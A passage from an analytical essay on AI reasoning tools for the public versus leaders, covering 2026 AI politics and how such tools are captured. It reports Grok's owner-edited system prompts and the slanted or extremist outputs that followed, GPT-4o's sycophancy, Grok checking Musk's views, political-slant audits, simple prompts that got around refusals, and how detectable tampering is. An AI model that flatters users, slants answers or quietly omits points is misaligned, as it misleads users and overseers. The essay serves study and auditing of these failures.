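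The White House accord followed at the end of September. Trump said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It has no legal force. The president and a handful of executives made the agreement when 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI.

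Better information probably wouldn't have changed the accord. The signatories knew that the public wanted more regulation, since they could read the polls. A voluntary agreement let the companies show concern while keeping control, and let the president act without passing a law he didn't want. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, and 21% chose AI companies. An outside auditor partly meets that preference, but a company can leave a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

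Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, made a similar complaint during a *Newsweek* discussion after the elections. He thought some industry leaders were asking for rules while hoping nobody would write strict ones. Penniman campaigns for reform and was describing other people's motives, so this is an informed suspicion. But if he is right, journalists and voters could still use AI tools, such as the reliability tracking that Forethought proposes, to expose the gap between what the companies say in public and what they lobby for.

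### What voters decided for themselves

Voters made one set of AI decisions directly, in 41 local ballot contests on data centres and similar developments in the United States on 3 November 2026. The side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, said that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly.

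The effects went beyond the ballot measures. Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the results don't show whether the change helped them. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, interpreted their shift as a response to public resistance, but acknowledged he hadn't seen either governor's private polling.

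A reasoning tool for voters would have had an audience in these contests. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. That is well above the 8% in Pew's survey, partly because it includes people who only planned to use AI. A tool could also have checked the disputed facts, such as how much water a data centre uses and how it affects electricity bills. Forethought's mock-up of a correction card addresses a claim of this kind. A good tool might have weakened the opposition in some towns and strengthened it in others.

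But facts may not have been decisive. Buchanan described focus groups in which people who were told that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix replied that those services already worked. This is a reasonable answer from someone who would live beside a data centre and gain little from it. Persily, too, warned against dismissing the objections as irrational. Mamo heard people complain less about any particular harm than about a world changing too fast for them to control.

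These votes show that ordinary citizens can have great influence when a question is local, concrete and on the ballot. They are much weaker evidence that citizens can reduce catastrophic risk. A town that refuses a data centre doesn't make the models that would have run there safer, and the developer may build in the next county. Refusals would slow AI development only if they became common enough to limit the supply of computing power, and even then they would slow careful and careless companies alike.

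### Mistakes and incentives in the five decisions

The table sorts the decisions by whether better information could plausibly have changed them.

| Decision | Who made it | Main pressure | What better information could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training | A few people at one company | A security failure | A lot: earlier knowledge of the weaknesses could have prevented the failure |
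| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | A few people at one company | Test results, after an accident | Little, since the company already had the results and acted on them |
| Refusing a national slowdown | The president | Competition with China | Some, if he really thinks the danger is a hoax |
| The White House accord | The president and a few executives | Public concern and the companies' interest in avoiding strict rules | Little for the signatories; voters might have demanded more |
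| Local votes on data centres | Voters | Bills, water and unease about AI | Some votes, in either direction |

Small groups made four of the five decisions, which supports the case for reaching leaders. But only one of them rested on a clear mistake of fact. In the others, leaders mostly either acted on what they knew or chose for reasons that a better forecast wouldn't remove.

Five cases are far too few for a percentage, and they aren't a random sample. A laboratory's decision to ignore an internal warning would never appear in such a table if no accident followed, and those are the decisions that a tool for leaders would most need to change. The deliberations were private, so the evidence about motives comes largely from the participants, who have reasons to present themselves as careful. Nobody can know what each participant would have done with better advice.

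### Estimating a leader's influence relative to a citizen's

The research on policy does allow a very rough estimate of the missing number. The correlation between public support and policy change is about 0.20. Suppose that half of all proposed changes happen, which gives the outcome a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and that support for them has a standard deviation of 20 points. Each extra point of support then goes with a rise in the chance of adoption of

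0.20 × 50 / 20 = 0.5 percentage points

One point of support among 100 million citizens is a million people. Suppose also that a strict testing rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A citizen who comes to support the rule then lowers that chance by

0.005 × 2 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000001 percentage points

In the earlier illustrations, ten of the 200 leaders hold nearly all the influence, and correcting one of those ten lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points. The average reduction across all 200 is then 0.005 points, 500,000 times the citizen's figure. Only the correlation comes from data. The other inputs are assumptions, and the next table shows the results when they change.

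| Assumption | Leader's influence relative to a citizen's |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 500,000 |
| Public support has only a tenth of its apparent effect, as Gilens and Page's results might suggest | 5,000,000 |
| AI becomes so prominent that public support has three times the effect | 167,000 |
| Only one in ten of leaders' dangerous choices is a mistake that information could correct | 50,000 |
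| Both of the last two | 17,000 |

With the middle estimates of uptake from the usage surveys, the two strategies tie when a leader has 32,500 times a citizen's influence, and reaching leaders is better above that figure. Reaching leaders is therefore better in the first four rows, though only narrowly in the fourth, and reaching citizens is better in the last. The result is most sensitive to the share of dangerous choices that are honest mistakes. Finnveden thinks this share is large, but we can't tell from the decisions of 2026 whether it is.

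The estimate favours the public tool by assuming that every corrected citizen moves towards the rule. If 60% moved towards it and 40% away, the net effect would be a fifth as large, and a leader would count for five times as many citizens in every row. Some leaders might also move away from the rule, if a good tool showed them that a danger they feared was smaller than they thought.

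## How tools for each audience can be captured

The comparisons so far mostly assume that nobody is distorting a tool's answers away from the truth. If such capture is likely or harmful enough, the world is better off without the tool, as follows from the earlier formula. The tool's owner, the staff who build it, a government, an outside manipulator or the user can all capture it. Most documented cases involve chatbots for the public, partly because so many people see their answers.

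### Four risks and whom they threaten

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought names epistemic misalignment as one of the two biggest risks. This is when a powerful tool steers people away from the truth without their noticing. It can happen without anyone intending it, when a system is trained on questions whose answers are hard to check. In Forethought's extreme example, misleading tools lead people to hand the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat digital minds that are.

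The other big risk is trust lock-in. Someone with an agenda could build a biased tool and present it as neutral. Forethought thinks it may be more likely that a mediocre product wins early users and then, for commercial reasons, promotes itself and disparages its rivals.

Forethought worries somewhat less about the other two risks, concentration of epistemic power and dependency. The first is the danger that people with the best tools outmanoeuvre everyone else. The second is the loss of reasoning skill, which Yang and colleagues also warn of, and it makes the other risks worse. Forethought doesn't sort the four risks by audience, but they can be roughly divided by the kinds of question each audience asks.

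| Risk | General public | Key decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Smaller for claims that records can settle | Larger, because nobody can quickly check advice on strategy |
| Trust lock-in | Larger, because a popular product can become a habit for millions | Smaller, though contracts and security approval can tie a ministry to one supplier |
| Concentration of epistemic power | Larger, since the public is the group left behind | A few leaders gain, and their rivals lose |
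| Dependency | More people affected | Fewer people affected, but they include those who most need to notice a bad answer |

Concentration doesn't require a faulty tool, so a strategy aimed at leaders has to deal with this risk even if everything else goes well.

### Owners who change the instructions

The clearest cases of tampering involve xAI's Grok. Companies steer chatbots partly through a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with the user's question. Changing it is much faster and cheaper than retraining the model. The table lists the main changes to Grok's instructions in 2025, as described in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) and *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*.

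| Date in 2025 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation | X users found it; xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and removed it |
| 14 May | An employee added an instruction about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok raised the subject in answers about baseball and a picture of a dog; xAI called the change unauthorised and undid it |
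| By 6 July | xAI told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler"; xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction for a time |
| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | Many answers moved to the right; four days later xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers |

xAI traced the July outburst to a faulty update that was live for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault.

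The *New York Times* measured the effect by asking the model 41 political questions from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, under each set of instructions. One was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May instructions, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it responded that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. Under the July instructions, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

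But the owner's control was imprecise. According to FlowingData (2025), more than half the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

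Business customers could use a version of Grok without these instructions, and its answers to the same 41 questions were much more neutral. The general public therefore got a more slanted tool than this narrower audience did. This is a point in favour of tools for leaders, who can ask for a version without the slant and may have staff who would notice if they didn't get it.

Grok has also favoured its owner, Elon Musk, without any known instruction to do so. In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views first. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI then instructed the model to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. In November, Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk said that users had manipulated it, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk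 blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. A model that looks up its owner's opinion before answering would give that owner particularly poor advice.

In the past, distorting what a society believes took the help of many people, any of whom could refuse or tell a reporter. Forethought expects automation to weaken this safeguard. A single employee was able to make the May change to Grok, though it was so clumsy that a reporter documented the results the same day.

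### Outsiders, governments and users

Outsiders can't edit a chatbot's instructions, but they can publish material for it to find. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian propaganda. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues later tested chatbots with their own questions and found disinformation in only about 5% of answers. They attributed this disinformation mostly to a shortage of reliable writing on obscure subjects, which leaves chatbots to rely on whatever exists. If they are right, chatbots are fairly unlikely to repeat false claims about well-covered subjects, but a new allegation about a little-known laboratory or safety test could be easy to plant.

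This kind of capture can also reach leaders, because a private briefing tool that searches the open web can pick up the same material. Forethought describes a future in which companies and governments with a lot of computing power distract everyone else but also reason worse themselves, because their AI systems learn from information they helped pollute. Forethought is unsure whether this is more likely than a future in which well-informed elites keep only the public confused.

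Governments can capture tools for either audience. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. An administration with strong views on what counts as neutral could use that order to influence the advice its own civil servants receive. A supplier might then have a commercial reason to play down a danger that the president has called a hoax, though there is no public evidence that any supplier has done so.

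Users can also skew a tool's answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in an article on voters who use chatbots to choose candidates, reports a warning that AI tends to mirror users' biases and to describe a candidate's views from the voter's perspective. Voters who already dislike a candidate may therefore get better-sounding reasons to vote as they had planned.

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which Gooen (2025) labels speculative fiction, imagines a future in which political groups each have their own reasoning agent. The most accurate agent is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and a rival has become very good at teaching its users to distrust it. Believers in each agent bet against one another, and the accurate agent wins at first. It loses its advantage when the others copy its beliefs about precise, near-term facts and develop worldviews that nobody can test. The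 agents then agree about the near term but still disagree about everything that takes decades to settle, which would include most questions about catastrophic risk. Managers in the story buy confident products that firms can customise to represent their own views.

### What audits of political slant measure

A slanted answer doesn't prove that anyone captured the tool. The slant may come from the text the model was trained on, the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or the sources it finds. Slant matters whatever its cause. Jillian Fisher at the University of Washington found that people of either party tended to mirror a model's bias after only a few interactions.

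Two audits from 2026 produced very different results for the same chatbots. *The Washington Post* classified chatbot answers in June, and *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, an article on the conservative site The Western Journal, summarises the results. ChatGPT's answers leaned left 80% of the time and right 3% of the time. Gemini's were balanced 93% of the time and Claude's 57%, and the rest leaned left. Grok's leaned left 40% of the time and right 33%. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, so the audit gives some reason to doubt that the training fully works.

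In October the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in American elections and told them not to hedge. The models could search the web, and the researchers asked about each of 479 races three times. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives enough of the published data to reconstruct the full results.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
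| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Independents and others | 13 | 24 |
| Refused to choose | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

News reports gave the result as 97% Democratic for GPT and 92% Republican for Grok, leaving out refusals and minor candidates. As shares of all answers, the figures are 75% and 66%, still very lopsided.

Grok leaned slightly left in the June audit and heavily right in the October one, probably for several reasons. The company may have changed the model, and one audit classified answers about policy while the other forced a choice between candidates. Search also mattered a great deal. When Convovo turned it off and supplied the candidates' names, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. In a smaller test of 30 races without search, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, according to UA.News' *Grok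 chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Grok made no choice in 27 of those races and chose Democrats in the other three.

Parikh suggested that GPT's preference came from the model itself, while Grok's came mostly from its searches and sources. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three. A builder can therefore influence answers through a commercial deal or a choice of search index, without writing a political instruction.

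OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, whereas most people use the ChatGPT app, which refused to answer the same question. The objection is reasonable, but Parikh said that simple prompts got around the apps' refusals and produced largely the same recommendations. Anyone who builds a reasoning tool on these models will also use the developer interface.

Factual answers are easier to audit than judgements. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks disinformation, tested chatbots on questions about how to vote and judged 12% of their answers capable of seriously misleading a voter. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Auditors can check such answers against official records, but no similar record shows which candidate deserves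 a vote. Most questions about AI policy involve both facts and judgement, so an audit could check a chatbot's facts about a testing law more easily than its view of whether the law is wise.

### Flattery, dependence and secrecy in tools for leaders

A tool for leaders is most likely to fail by agreeing with them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they proposed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained that training had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Routine tests and user trials had looked good, and the company had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues later that year, people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became surer that they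 were right and trusted that model more.

These were ordinary users, and no published experiment has tested flattery on ministers or chief executives. But leaders already have subordinates who avoid giving them bad news, and a supplier that depends on one large contract has a strong reason to keep the customer happy.

Agreement with a tool also becomes less informative when the tool flatters its user. In the earlier example, the laboratory executive judges 60% of models correctly and the independent adviser judges 80% correctly. They agree in 56% of cases (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and when they agree they are right 86% of the time (0.48 / 0.56). If the adviser instead echoes the executive in a random half of all cases, they agree in 78% of cases (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56), but when they agree they are right only 69% of the time (0.54 / 0.78).

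| | Honest adviser | Adviser that echoes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| How often they agree | 56% | 78% |
| How often they are right when they agree | 86% | 69% |

The executive hears agreement more often, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. Someone used to an honest adviser would be 86% sure after hearing agreement, but would be right only 69% of the time.

Regulators also have the problem that the companies they regulate make the best tools. Like the foresight experts, officials probably rely mostly on products from large AI developers and their partners. An agency that asks a company's model what to look for in that company's safety report might get nine good questions and never learn that the model left out a tenth. No public case shows a company doing this on purpose, but an omission is very hard to prove, and ordinary training choices could cause one by accident.

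In *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, a memorandum for the Finnish organisation Sitra, Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026) argue that technology giants already have far greater research capacity than is available elsewhere. Policymakers and researchers who can't get or interpret the same information find it harder to question the companies' decisions. If policymakers also relied on the companies' tools to interpret that information, the gap could widen without anyone noticing.

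Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. A minister's questions and the tool's answers are confidential, so journalists can't compare the answers with those other people receive. Even an honest supplier might not see the conversations if the government runs the model on its own secure systems.

### A watched tool and an unwatched one

A public tool is a larger prize, since whoever controls it can influence millions of people, but many users also have the chance to notice. Suppose each distorted answer has a small, independent probability *q* that someone recognises the distortion and reports it. After *n* such answers, the chance that at least one person has done so is

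1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each distorted answer has a one in 10,000 chance (*q*) of exposing the tampering, a public tool that gives 100,000 distorted answers is almost certain to be caught. A tool that gives 200 leaders ten distorted answers each has only an 18% chance of being caught. If the distortions are subtle enough that *q* is one in ten million, even the public tool has only a 1% chance of being caught.

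People quickly noticed the crude instructions in Grok's prompt in February and May 2025. But after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok still gave softened answers about whether Musk and Trump spread misinformation, and tests in April showed that its earlier criticism had not returned. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have other controls, such as fine-tuning, that don't appear in the prompt. The model may also have changed for unrelated reasons.

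One distorted answer can do more damage in a private tool for decision-makers than in a public one. Rough estimates from policy research put a leader's influence at between 17,000 and five million times a citizen's, so misleading one leader could matter as much as misleading a large city. A manipulator needs to succeed only once, at the right moment. Public tools look safer against crude tampering but not against slow, subtle bias, and bias in a popular model would also affect leaders who use it.

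### How far anyone has tested the remedies

Open audits have the best record. Convovo published its code and every answer, including refusals, so outsiders could recalculate its headline figures. Miyazaki and Hall designed a larger audit for an eleven-party election in Japan. They gave five models invented voter profiles and varied the voter's gender, region and policy views across 36,300 observations, so that a change in the recommended party could be traced to one feature of the voter. These audits don't yet show that companies correct a slant after one is found. xAI reversed its worst changes in response to public outrage over particular answers, not an audit.

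Nobody has published a comparable audit of a confidential briefing tool. Auditors could give the tool invented documents with known flaws and check whether its briefing mentions the flaws. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI showed that outsiders can examine secret systems, although they looked for security weaknesses, not slanted advice.

In May 2025, xAI promised to post Grok's system prompts on GitHub, the public code-sharing site, and to review changes more strictly. Two months later, it blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend "politically correct" people. Willison wrote in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the published history. He recommended publishing each new prompt automatically, because the manual process had failed. As of September 2026, the company, now SpaceXAI, had released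 new versions of Grok but had not updated the published file since 18 November 2025. Convovo also found that each request to Grok 4.7 through the developers' interface carried about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

Published instructions are still useful because they make it much easier to reconstruct a chatbot's earlier behaviour, as the *New York Times* did. But they would not have shown GPT's preference for Democrats if that preference lies in the model itself, as Parikh thinks.

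Having several rival tools protects people who consult more than one. In Convovo's test the two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races, and anyone who saw both answers would have realised they couldn't treat either as neutral. Suppose two tools each mislead on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both mislead on only 4%, but if both rely on the same polluted sources, the figure could be close to 20%. Rivals can also share an interest. Chatbots from competing laboratories may cancel out each other's party bias, but the laboratories might all prefer weaker regulation. And most people will probably use only one tool, perhaps the one that suits their politics, as in Gooen's story.

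Finnveden proposes giving governments, companies and opposition parties strong AI advice at about the same time, to prevent concentration of epistemic power. No country appears to have tried this. Equal access to a model wouldn't mean equal advice, because a government could give the model secret documents that the opposition has never seen. And if everyone used the same captured model, they would all be misled in the same direction. The proposal would therefore work best with rival suppliers and some way for a legislature to see what information the government's tool uses.

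At least one experiment is encouraging for public-interest builders. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that used data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, during the 2024 elections. Among 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, those who used the guide rated it accurate and unbiased, and they chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences than a comparison group did. The ratings are weak evidence, since participants in an earlier experiment preferred the chatbot that deceived them. The closer match with policy preferences is stronger evidence. But the guide was built for voters and relied on a trusted database, and no such database exists for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

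Independent builders also lack the money to keep up with the largest developers. Forethought suggests they focus on publicly evaluating other people's tools, which should cost less than building competing ones. It warns them against holding back for fear of causing lock-in, because another tool would then take the early lead.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose standards that such evaluators could apply. They want AI systems to show that they are competent, make claims that others can prove wrong, and record where information came from. They work for Google, which sells some of the tools that the standards would cover, and their framework has not been tried. Requiring testable claims would limit the retreat into untestable worldviews that Gooen describes. This requirement would be harder to apply to a confidential briefing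 on whether to release a model, because the people who asked for the briefing may be the only ones able to test its claims.
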